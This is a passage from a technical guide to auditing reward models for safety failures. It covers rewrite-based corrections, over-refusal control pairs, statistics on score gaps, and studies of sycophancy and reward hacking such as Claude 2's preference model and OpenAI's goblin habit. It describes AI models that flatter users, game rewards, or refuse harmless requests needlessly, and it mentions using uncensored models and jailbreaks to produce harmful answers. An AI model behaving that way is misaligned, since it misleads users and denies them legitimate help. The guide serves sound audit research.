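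The correction is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing their scores correctly gives a difference of zero.

Applied to a failure transcript, the method looks like this. Let x be the prompt and y the harmful response. The rewriter turns y into a safe version, y₁, and then turns y₁ back into a harmful version, y₂. With r for the reward,

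uncorrected score gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y)

corrected score gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

As the share of misspelt words rose, the uncorrected estimate of the vowel's effect drifted further from zero, while the corrected one stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works under two assumptions, both of which are hard to meet in safety audits. One is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. But making a response safe tends to remove figures and steps, and making it harmful again means inventing new ones, so y₂ may be longer or less accurate than y. The team should compare the two rewritten sets for length, formatting and detail, and have a specialist check that y₂ is as harmful as y.

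The other assumption is that side effects add the same amount to the reward whether the text is harmful or safe. This fails for rewards like Meta's, which switches from one preference model to another at a threshold. A tidier layout might then count fully in one version of the text and not at all in the other. It is safer to apply the correction to the separate component scores than to the combined total.

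Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average over many texts, so a single double rewrite can still be off by a good deal. The audit should also include the original response, because that is what the policy wrote. The corrected gap estimates how harm affects the reward, while the gap computed with the original text shows which of two particular responses the reward model scores higher.

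A safety-trained rewriter will probably refuse to produce y₂, so the team may need to use an uncensored model in a controlled setting. Alternatively, the team can ask the original rewriter to reword y without changing its meaning, if it will comply, and compare that text with y₁. Both texts then carry traces of the same rewriter, although the traces may differ because rewording a response and making it safe are different tasks.

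Using double rewrites, Reber and colleagues found that length affects reward models much less than simple comparisons had suggested. They argue that much of the apparent length bias may come from how people measure it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method and found a far weaker preference for wordier text (60.1%) than for structure (89.5%). If the team can't match everything, it should probably match structure first.

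A rewrite can also add a surface feature while leaving the harm unchanged. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses GPT-4o to insert one cue into the worse response in a pair. The cue may make the text seem more complete, professional or credible, but the meaning and real quality stay the same. The paper uses the results to retrain reward models. In an audit, the same edit shows how fragile a correct ranking is. If adding headings to the harmful response is enough to make it outscore the safe one, the reward model's preference for safety is too weak to rely on.

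### Control pairs

Every pair so far has a harmful response that should lose. The team also needs control pairs in which refusing is wrong.

The RewardBench benchmark (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*) shows how easily a bias towards refusing goes unnoticed without pairs in which the answer should win. Its safety section has 740 pairs, and the refusal should win in 490 of them. The answer should win in the other 250, which come from XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words in them. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four models ranked correctly.

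| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

The first three models score the same on dangerous requests and differ most in the last column. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model whose own probabilities serve as the reward (as do StableLM's), scored the needless refusal above the proper answer in most of the harmless cases. UltraRM has the opposite fault. Lambert and colleagues describe it as focused on helpfulness, without a strong notion of safety.

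A reward model that always ranked the refusal first would win 490 of the 740 pairs, or 66%. It would score close to 100% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where each of the 450 items has one non-compliant response, which should win, and three compliant ones. The leading models in Malik and colleagues' results score up to 96.9% on this section. Those scores may well reflect good judgment, but a model that simply favoured refusals could score just as high.

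It also leaves out most of the ladder. In the published example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The winning response refuses and mentions the risk of infection, and the three losing responses explain how to build the gun. None of the four helps with the safe part of the request, for instance by explaining how to choose a licensed studio.

For its own controls, the team should write harmless requests that resemble the failing one in topic and tone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary computing question. If the failing request was a technical question styled as an engineering exercise, the controls should be engineering exercises too. Computing questions would not show whether the reward penalises that whole subject.

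*RM-Bench* offers a good method for building these pairs. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate both the proper answer and the needless refusal, adding a system prompt that made it over-cautious for the refusal. Auditors can do the same with the policy, as long as they remove the extra prompt before scoring.

The other kind of control pairs a fully harmful answer to an openly dangerous request with a good refusal. Any working safety reward should score the refusal higher nearly every time. If it doesn't, the team should suspect its pipeline before the reward. The team may have reversed a sign, lost an end-of-turn marker, or loaded only the helpfulness half of a combined reward, which could produce results like UltraRM's.

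### From one transcript to six scored texts

The numbers in this example are invented. A red-teamer asks a dangerous technical question, framed as an engineering exercise with no stated purpose. The policy answers in full, with headings, in 610 words. The team samples the policy another 64 times and finds a curt refusal, a good refusal and a detailed safe answer. The safe answer explains the general principles, the legal limits and how licensed professionals handle the work. The team then has a rewriter make the recorded answer safe, and then make the safe version harmful again.

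| Text | Origin | Words | Score | Gap from recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful answer | Policy | 610 | 2.6 | |
| Curt refusal | Policy | 12 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| Good refusal | Policy | 110 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Safe answer | Policy | 590 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| Harmful answer made safe | Rewriter | 600 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Harmful again | Rewriter | 605 | 2.0 | |

The team would have reported a clear ranking error if it had compared the harmful answer only with the good refusal, and no error if it had used only the policy's own safe answer. The rewritten safe version also seems to rank below the harmful answer, scoring 2.3 against 2.6. But rewriting the harmful answer twice left it harmful and still lowered its score from 2.6 to 2.0, so the rewriter's style accounts for a drop of about 0.6. The corrected gap is 2.3 − 2.0, or +0.3, which agrees with the result for the policy's own safe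 answer.

The reward therefore seems to favour safe content slightly when the texts match. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 means people would choose the safe answer about 57% of the time, which is a weak preference for something this important. The refusals score far lower than the harmful answers. If the policy mostly wrote refusals and harmful answers to such prompts during training, the reward pushed it towards the harmful ones, even though the best response scores highest. The team would next look at what the policy wrote in training and repeat the comparison on more transcripts.

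People should confirm the labels before the texts are scored. Two reviewers who know the developer's safety policy can independently read each text, without knowing where it came from, and decide whether it is harmful and which rung it belongs on. A specialist should check technical content, because a layperson often can't tell whether instructions would work or whether a supposedly safe answer reveals the crucial step. If the reviewers disagree, a third can decide, or the team can drop the text.

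An AI judge can help sort responses, but it sometimes mislabels them. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to detect refusals. With its first prompt, the judge frequently missed replies that declined without saying so, such as by explaining that the context was too unclear to decide. An AI judge that supplied part of the training reward shouldn't also supply the labels, because the audit would then be checking the judge against itself.

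Labels need more checking as the distinctions on the ladder get finer. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to label their harmlessness pairs, some of which compare two harmless responses. People agreed with those labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's simpler choice between a refusal and a harmful response. If the people were right in every disagreement, a perfect reward model would appear wrong on 22% of the pairs. The team should finalize its labels before scoring, because people are more likely to revisit pairs whose scores surprised them.

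## Measuring score gaps and their uncertainty

Once the labels are final and the pipeline has scored every text, the team has one or more score gaps for each prompt. Different ways of summarizing these gaps can support opposite conclusions, so the team should choose its measures before it sees the scores.

### Four measures

The ranking-error rate is the share of pairs with a negative gap. It is easy to explain, but it counts a gap of -0.01 the same as a gap of -5, and a mildly harmful answer the same as a gravely harmful one. The mean gap takes size into account, but one huge gap can outweigh many small errors. The median gap ignores such outliers, so it can stay positive even when 40% of the pairs have large negative gaps.

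It also helps to report the share of near-ties, pairs with a gap too small to rely on. For a preference model, a gap of 0.2 in either direction is a reasonable cut-off, because it means a predicted split of about 55 to 45. The share of near-ties suggests how many rankings a slight change in wording could reverse, but it doesn't show which response scored higher.

The table shows three invented rewards, each tested on ten pairs.

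| Reward | Score gaps | Error rate | Mean | Median | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three of −0.1, three of +0.1, three of +0.2, one of +0.3 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| B | −3, −2.5, −2, +1, +1.5, +2, +2, +2.5, +3, +3 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0% |
| C | six of −0.5, three of +0.5, one of +9 | 60% | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0% |

A and B have the same error rate, but A barely distinguishes harmful responses from safe ones, while B usually distinguishes them and is badly wrong on three pairs. B and C have the same mean, although C scores the harmful response higher than the safe one most of the time.

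The fourth measure divides each gap by the usual spread of scores on that prompt. A gap of 0.4 is large if the policy's ordinary answers differ by about 0.2, and negligible if they differ by 4. The team can estimate the spread by scoring about 16 samples from the policy and taking the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO, a common training algorithm, does a similar division, so for those runs the standardised gap is closer to what drove training than the raw gap is. The standardised gap is misleading when the policy writes nearly the same refusal every time, because the spread is then close to zero and a trivial gap looks enormous. The team should therefore report the raw gap as well.

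### Why raw scores can't be pooled

All four measures start by subtracting one score from another on the same prompt. A preference model's overall score level can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparing the average of all the harmful scores with the average of all the safe ones can reverse the result.

Suppose the team scores ten samples on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, nine harmful answers score 5 and one safe answer scores 6. On the second, one harmful answer scores −1 and nine safe answers score 0. The safe answers score 1 point higher on both prompts. But if the team pools the samples, the harmful answers average 4.4 and the safe ones 0.6, so harmful answers appear to score 3.8 points higher. Audits are prone to this mistake because the policy fails often on some prompts and rarely on others.

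A team can check how much a reward's level varies between prompts by comparing average rewards on longer and shorter prompts, as *Poolwise* (2026) does for 17 public scorers. Subtracting the score of an ideal response from the scores of other responses to the same prompt also removes that prompt's level.

### Failures need a comparison group

In a hypothetical audit, a team builds 200 pairs from failure transcripts, and the reward model scores the harmful response higher in 62 of them. That is an error rate of 31%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 38%. These pairs alone can't show that the reward model is unusually bad on failures, because it might err just as often on similar prompts that the policy handles safely.

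The team therefore builds another 200 pairs from comparable prompts on which the policy behaved safely. The reward model scores the harmful response higher in 24 of these, or 12%, with an interval of about 8% to 17%. The rate for the failure pairs is 19 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 11 to 27. This difference is the informative figure because it shows that ranking errors are more common where the policy failed.

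"Comparable" means the same kind of attack, harm category, language and number of turns. If the failures are disguised requests and the safe cases are openly dangerous ones, the 19-point gap may exist only because disguised requests are harder to score. "Behaved safely" also needs a definition, since one safe reply proves little. Even 64 safe samples out of 64 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4.6%.

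The second set has no recorded harmful responses, so the team has to produce them. It is best to generate them with the policy itself, using an extra instruction or a forced opening that the team deletes before scoring. If that fails, the team can use a model without safety training, but its different style may lower its scores and so inflate the difference between the sets.

Pushed answers may also differ from spontaneous ones. The team can check by producing pushed answers for the failure prompts too. If those won in 20% of pairs, compared with 31% for the recorded answers, then 11 points of the 19-point gap would come from how the team obtained the texts, and the fair comparison would be 20% with 12%, a gap of 8 points.

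The two rates give the chance of a ranking error on prompts where the policy failed and on prompts where it behaved safely. People often want the chance of a failure given a ranking error instead, which also depends on how common failures are. If the policy fails on 5% of such prompts, the invented rates imply that it fails on about 12% of the prompts that the reward model ranks wrongly and about 4% of the rest. Of all the failures, 69% would occur on prompts with no ranking error.

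### Starting from all prompts

Another way to get a comparison is to start from every test prompt, failed or not. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on questions about images, some of which the model should refuse. They compared each trained model's output with that of the earlier model it started from, which had learned only by imitating examples. Their measure, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR), is

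NRFR = P(the trained model's output is a failure, given that r(trained output) > r(earlier output))

where r is the training reward. They compare it with the failure rate over all prompts. A larger NRFR means that failures are concentrated where training raised the reward.

A separate, much larger model judged which outputs were failures, looking mostly for needless refusals and generic or templated answers rather than harmful help. On ambiguous prompts, the simplest reward gave 2.0 points for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer, before small adjustments for length and repetition. On unambiguous prompts, this reward led to failures in 42.6% of outputs from the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and 18.3% from the largest (32 billion). A reward that also checked the answer against a reference lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. NRFR was higher than the overall failure rate in all four cases,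 but the gap was smaller with the reference-checking reward.

Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. NRFR alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier output was also a failure. If both models refused needlessly but the reward model scored the trained model's refusal higher, the case still counts as newly rewarded. The overall failure rate is also a weak baseline. When training raises the reward on 95% of prompts, the two rates cover nearly the same outputs and can't differ by much.

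In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 prompts, the reward rises on 600, and 90 of the new outputs on those prompts are harmful (15%). On the other 400, 10 are harmful (2.5%). Comparing 15% with 2.5% is more informative than comparing it with the overall rate of 10%, which includes the 600 prompts where the reward rose. If the earlier model's output was already harmful in 50 of the 90 cases, only 40 of those failures are new.

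### Transcripts from the same attack family

The intervals so far assume that every pair is independent, but pairs from red-teaming rarely are. A red-teamer who finds a trick that works might try it on thirty topics, and the reward model will probably score most of those transcripts similarly.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. These treat the groups as independent but allow for similarity within each one. In his tests, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same questions into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary error. Because the ratio varies this much, the correction has to be calculated from the data.

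Suppose each set in the invented audit contains 20 attack families of ten pairs each, and ranking errors within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so 200 pairs are about as informative as 54 independent ones. If the two sets share no families, the interval for the 19-point difference widens from 11–27 points to about 4–34 points, which still narrowly excludes zero.

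Resampling gives the same kind of correction and also works for medians. The team draws 20 families at random with replacement, keeps every pair from each family drawn, and recomputes the result. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the failures and safe cases come from the same families, which also makes them more comparable, each draw should include both kinds of case from every family drawn. Families that are hard for the reward model then raise both error rates together, which usually narrows the interval for the difference.

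If there are no clear families, the team should resample by prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. An audit with several safe alternatives per prompt has the same problem, since the alternatives are all compared with the same harmful response and the comparisons are therefore not independent.

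Adding new families therefore helps much more than adding transcripts from the same 20 families. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 12% to 22%, the team needs about 220 independent pairs in each set. With the clustering above, that becomes about 800 pairs, or 80 families of ten.

### Judges that change their verdicts

An AI judge whose verdicts vary between runs adds another source of uncertainty. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation in the answers. Collecting K answers per question divides only the second part by K.

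In his example with yes-or-no scores, going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. A few verdicts per pair are therefore worthwhile, but the team should spend the rest of its budget on more prompts. It should first average the verdicts for each pair, so that ten verdicts on one pair are not counted as ten pairs.

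Miller advises against reducing random variation by setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most likely output. This can change the average score or turn random variation into differences between questions, which repeated runs can't remove. If training ran the judge at a higher temperature, using zero in an audit would also change the reward.

The team should compare two versions of a reward on the same pairs, and repeated runs help here too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error of a comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

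Some judges choose the better of two responses shown together, and the order can affect their choice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges in both orders and measured how far the rate at which each chose the first response departed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. With a 19.2-point bias, if an audit always put the harmful response in the favoured position, that response would win about 69% of the time against equally good responses.

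The direction of the bias can vary even for the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite when the same model compared summaries: in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected its choice, it picked whichever summary came second. A team therefore has to measure the effect with its own prompts. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect tends to be largest when the responses are close in quality, so it is especially likely to affect comparisons involving disguised requests with careful partial answers.

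The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if both orders agree. An audit can do the same and report disagreements as near-ties. It should also report the result in the order training used, because any bias from that order was part of the reward.

### Many tests at once

A combined reward may have ten components, and the team may test each on four classes of harm. If there is no real score gap in any of the 40 tests, a 5% significance level will still produce two false positives on average.

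The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / (number of tests). It then counts the last p-value at or below its threshold, and all those before it, as findings. Suppose ten tests give 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and five values above 0.2. The first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three count as findings, although five are below 0.05.

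*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this procedure that sets each test's threshold according to how likely it is that there is no effect to find. The paper's main contribution is a test of whether small, realistic changes weaken a reward model's correct preferences. The researchers took pairs from RM-Bench and changed either the prompt or the responses in ten ways. Prompt changes included typos, a random username and quotation marks for emphasis, and response changes included synonyms, extra length, Markdown and translation.

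For each pair, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the score gap into the model's confidence in the better response, then measured how much the change lowered that confidence. If a change has no systematic effect, each pair's confidence is as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often this produces a drop at least as large as the real one. It doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and they often did not. A team with clustered transcripts should flip the signs for each family of transcripts together.

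The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. It measures how consistent the drop is, which is easy to mistake for how serious it is. If confidence fell from about 0.99 to 0.98 on every pair, and the drops had a standard deviation of 0.005, no ranking would change, but the effect size would be 2, which is very large.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models. On prompts that should be refused, 19 models had a significant drop after at least one change, and all 19 still did at the stricter 1% level. Synonyms caused a significant drop in 17 models. The largest effect was 1.224, for internlm2-20b-reward after translation. On harmless prompts, 21 models had at least one significant drop.

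The two sets are most useful side by side. This table shows how much adding emphasis marks to the prompt lowers confidence in the right response. Negative numbers mean that confidence rose.

| Reward model | Should answer | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.203 | −1.319 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.417 | −0.661 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | −1.003 | 0.536 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | −0.599 | 0.376 |
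| UltraRM-13b | 0.187 | 0.870 |

The emphasis marks moved the first two models towards refusing everything and the two internlm2 models towards answering everything. Only UltraRM became less confident in the right response on both sets. In an audit without harmless control pairs, the first two models would appear more robust, even though they had only become more inclined to refuse.

The safety results on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, appear to contain an error. Three gains in confidence are marked as significant, even though the test can detect only drops. All three belong to one model, which also has significant drops, so the count of 23 out of 26 models with at least one drop is unaffected.

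Zang and colleagues also tested whether these effects predict training outcomes by using ten of the reward models to train chat policies with and without the changes. Reward models with larger drops in confidence produced policies that suffered more from the changes, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in ranking accuracy was a much weaker predictor (−0.261, not significant). This is a good reason to report gap sizes along with the error rate. But the experiment covered general chat rather than safety, and it used five models chosen for low risk and five for high risk, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

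## Preference models: what re-scoring has found

Researchers have re-scored many outputs with preference models, but mostly to study flattery, false claims and odd verbal habits, and few have looked at dangerous answers. The error rates from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often a preference model scores a dangerous answer above a safe one, especially as developers often collect separate comparisons for safety. The methods transfer much better, because they only need pairs in which one response is known to be worse. Some of the patterns probably transfer too, because flattering and dangerous answers both go along with what the user seems to want, while the better response has to push back.

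### Flattery and the Claude 2 preference model

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from the TruthfulQA question set and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers also asked Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true and used its answers to sort them into eight levels of difficulty, with those rated most likely to be true as the hardest.

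The researchers compared three kinds of response. A "baseline truthful" response, written by a person, corrects the user without giving details. A "helpful truthful" response also explains why the user is wrong, and a sycophantic response agrees with the user as persuasively as possible. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote the last two kinds. For the sycophantic ones, they drew 4,096 samples and kept the one scored highest by that version's preference model.

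The Claude 2 preference model scored the sycophantic answer above the baseline truthful one 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful truthful answer above the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% is easy to misread because it compares a bare correction written by a person with the most persuasive of 4,096 machine-written answers, so the two differ in detail and style as well as truth. The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, but one that still favours flattery if only the sycophantic answers were selected for persuasiveness, as seems to be the case. Sharma and colleagues used this selection deliberately, to get answers like those a very capable sycophantic model might write. The 45% also rests on a small sample. If the eight levels are equal in size, the hardest has about 33 misconceptions, which gives a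 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 62%.

Crowd-workers who compared the sycophantic and helpful truthful answers without internet access also tended to choose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More feedback of the same kind might therefore not fix the preference model. The same problem could arise with dangerous technical answers if the people comparing them can't tell which details make an answer dangerous.

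In another experiment, the researchers told the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used different scorers to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful responses first would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because no sample was truthful in those cases. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

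They also tried the same preference model with text added before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this text, the model picked truthful responses somewhat more often, though still much less often than the ideal scorer. The preference model could therefore detect some of the falsehoods, but normally gave them too little weight.

Auditors can use this test by adding a request for safe answers before the conversation and re-scoring both responses. If the score gap turns positive, the preference model can probably detect the harm but gives it too little weight. If the gap stays negative, the model may not detect the harm at all.

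These ranking errors did not consistently lead to sycophantic behaviour. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary responses, the selected responses were less likely to change an answer to suit the user's stated belief or to repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more feedback slanted towards the user's opinion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

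### What later studies revised

The problem extends beyond one old preference model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions where each model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favored that answer.

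| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column should be 100%, since the reward models had already ranked these answers correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B stopped preferring the right answer about 11% of the time even when the user suggested that answer, so some of its 30.8% may be instability rather than flattery. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never did this, which makes its 58.3% much clearer evidence of flattery. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, so a high benchmark score does not rule out this fault.

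Fein and colleagues also looked for a direction in the reward models' internal activations that tracked agreement with the user, and tried removing it. This method worked for simpler biases such as length, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Sycophancy may therefore be hard to remove from a finished preference model.

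Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether score gaps predict the effects of optimisation. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

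They then sampled N responses from an ordinary chat model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap matters, although best-of-N selection is simpler than reinforcement learning, and they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting point, but the researchers reported that result for all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether the two groups of prompts differed.

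The average gap can also be misleading about which behavior training will increase. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the standard objective, agreement becomes more common on a prompt only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. A few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 4, while every correcting response scores 1. The correcting responses have the higher mean, 1 against 0.4. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with β at 5 lowers that to about 48%, but training with β at 1 raises it to about 70%. Auditors should therefore include the highest-scoring harmful responses they can find, as well as typical ones.

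Researchers have also revised the explanation for the bias. The earlier explanation came from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, part of the Claude 2 preference model's training data. Of 23 features, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. This suggested that people reward flattery and that preference models learn from them to do the same.

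Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, complicate that account by checking whether the user was right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and used an AI grader to label the user's claims and how far each response agreed with them. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

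There were exceptions among users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The pressure to flatter therefore depends a good deal on who makes the comparisons and what they are asked to judge. The new study doesn't overturn the Claude 2 results, because it examined human choices rather than preference model scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims could still teach a model to reward agreement in general.

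Some of the bias may come from the language model a reward model is built on rather than from the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models and found that they inherit biases this way. The three Skywork models in the table share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and they favored wrong suggestions between 24% and 43% of the time. Size explains some of that spread, but the two 8-billion-parameter models also differ by 7 points. Cleaning the comparison data may therefore not be enough to remove a blind spot.

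### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation of creature words is closer to a real audit than any of these studies, because staff used the company's own reward signals and training outputs. They first found in usage data that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. With GPT-5.4, they noticed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

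Re-scoring then pointed to the Nerdy reward, which tended to favour outputs with creature words such as "goblin" in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, not of pairs, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the score gaps. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Removing only the creature words and re-scoring would show whether the words themselves raised the score. Training could spread the words whether or not they did, since it makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely.

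The comparison could explain only part of the habit, because a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, where training never applied this reward. The habit grew at nearly the same rate with and without the personality, which is evidence that it spread from one setting to the other. A second cause acting on both could produce the same pattern, but the Nerdy reward was the signal that stood out in the audit.

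This could have spread through the fine-tuning examples. In GPT-5.5's examples, staff found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so it won't be clear how much each step contributed to any drop in later models.

A dangerous habit could spread in the same way. Suppose a reward for staying in character during role-play scores harmful answers too highly, and the policy starts giving such answers in ordinary conversations. Re-scoring one of those conversations with the reward for ordinary conversations could then show no error. The team should also test similar responses under the other rewards in the same training run.

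### Harmlessness across a whole dataset

A regression can estimate how much a preference model rewards harmlessness in general. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model from OpenAssistant with 435 million parameters. They used the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features. They then fitted

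r(t) = a + b₁f₁(t) + b₂f₂(t) + … + error

where r(t) is the score of text t, and each f is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant a differs between prompts, so the regression compares texts that share a prompt. Each b estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

The estimate for harmlessness was 2.09 points, on scores that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on HH-RLHF, had an estimate of −0.85, so it scored harmless text lower. Training on the HH-RLHF comparisons evidently taught the reward model to favour harmlessness. The estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 during the same training.

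Even so, the trained reward model scored the response that people had rejected higher in 26% of all pairs. In 18% it had also been wrong before this training, and in the other 8% it had been right. Many of these may not be real errors. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its ratings matched the human choice 86% of the time where the reward model had been right both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had been wrong both times. GPT-4 Turbo's labels can also be wrong, and Revel and colleagues found that some changed when a different model did the labelling.

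An average like 2.09 can also hide a type of harmful answer that the reward model fails to penalize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful answers normally lose 2.1 points but gain 0.3 when the request is disguised, and that 5% of the harmful answers respond to disguised requests. An ordinary regression would show a penalty of about 2.0 points, which looks fine. To find the problem, the team has to suspect it already and add a feature for harmful answers to disguised requests.

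Public safety benchmarks test dangerous help more directly, but their harmful answers can be unrepresentative. Most recent models refused correctly when Malik and colleagues were building RewardBench 2, so the team added harmful answers produced with simple jailbreaks in the system prompt. These may be easier to recognise than what a skilled red-teamer gets from a disguised request. Results also vary between benchmarks. Zang and colleagues found much greater fragility on RewardBench 2's safety prompts than on RM-Bench's, with several times the total risk for some models.

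A few apparent reward model errors are faults in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six safety items in RewardBench 2. In one, the response labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while a response labeled wrong writes a short piece of fan fiction. A reward model that scored the fan fiction higher would be marked wrong for preferring the better response. Six items out of 450 barely affect the overall score, but they will be overrepresented among the ranking errors that a team studies individually.

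### From ranking errors to a named bias

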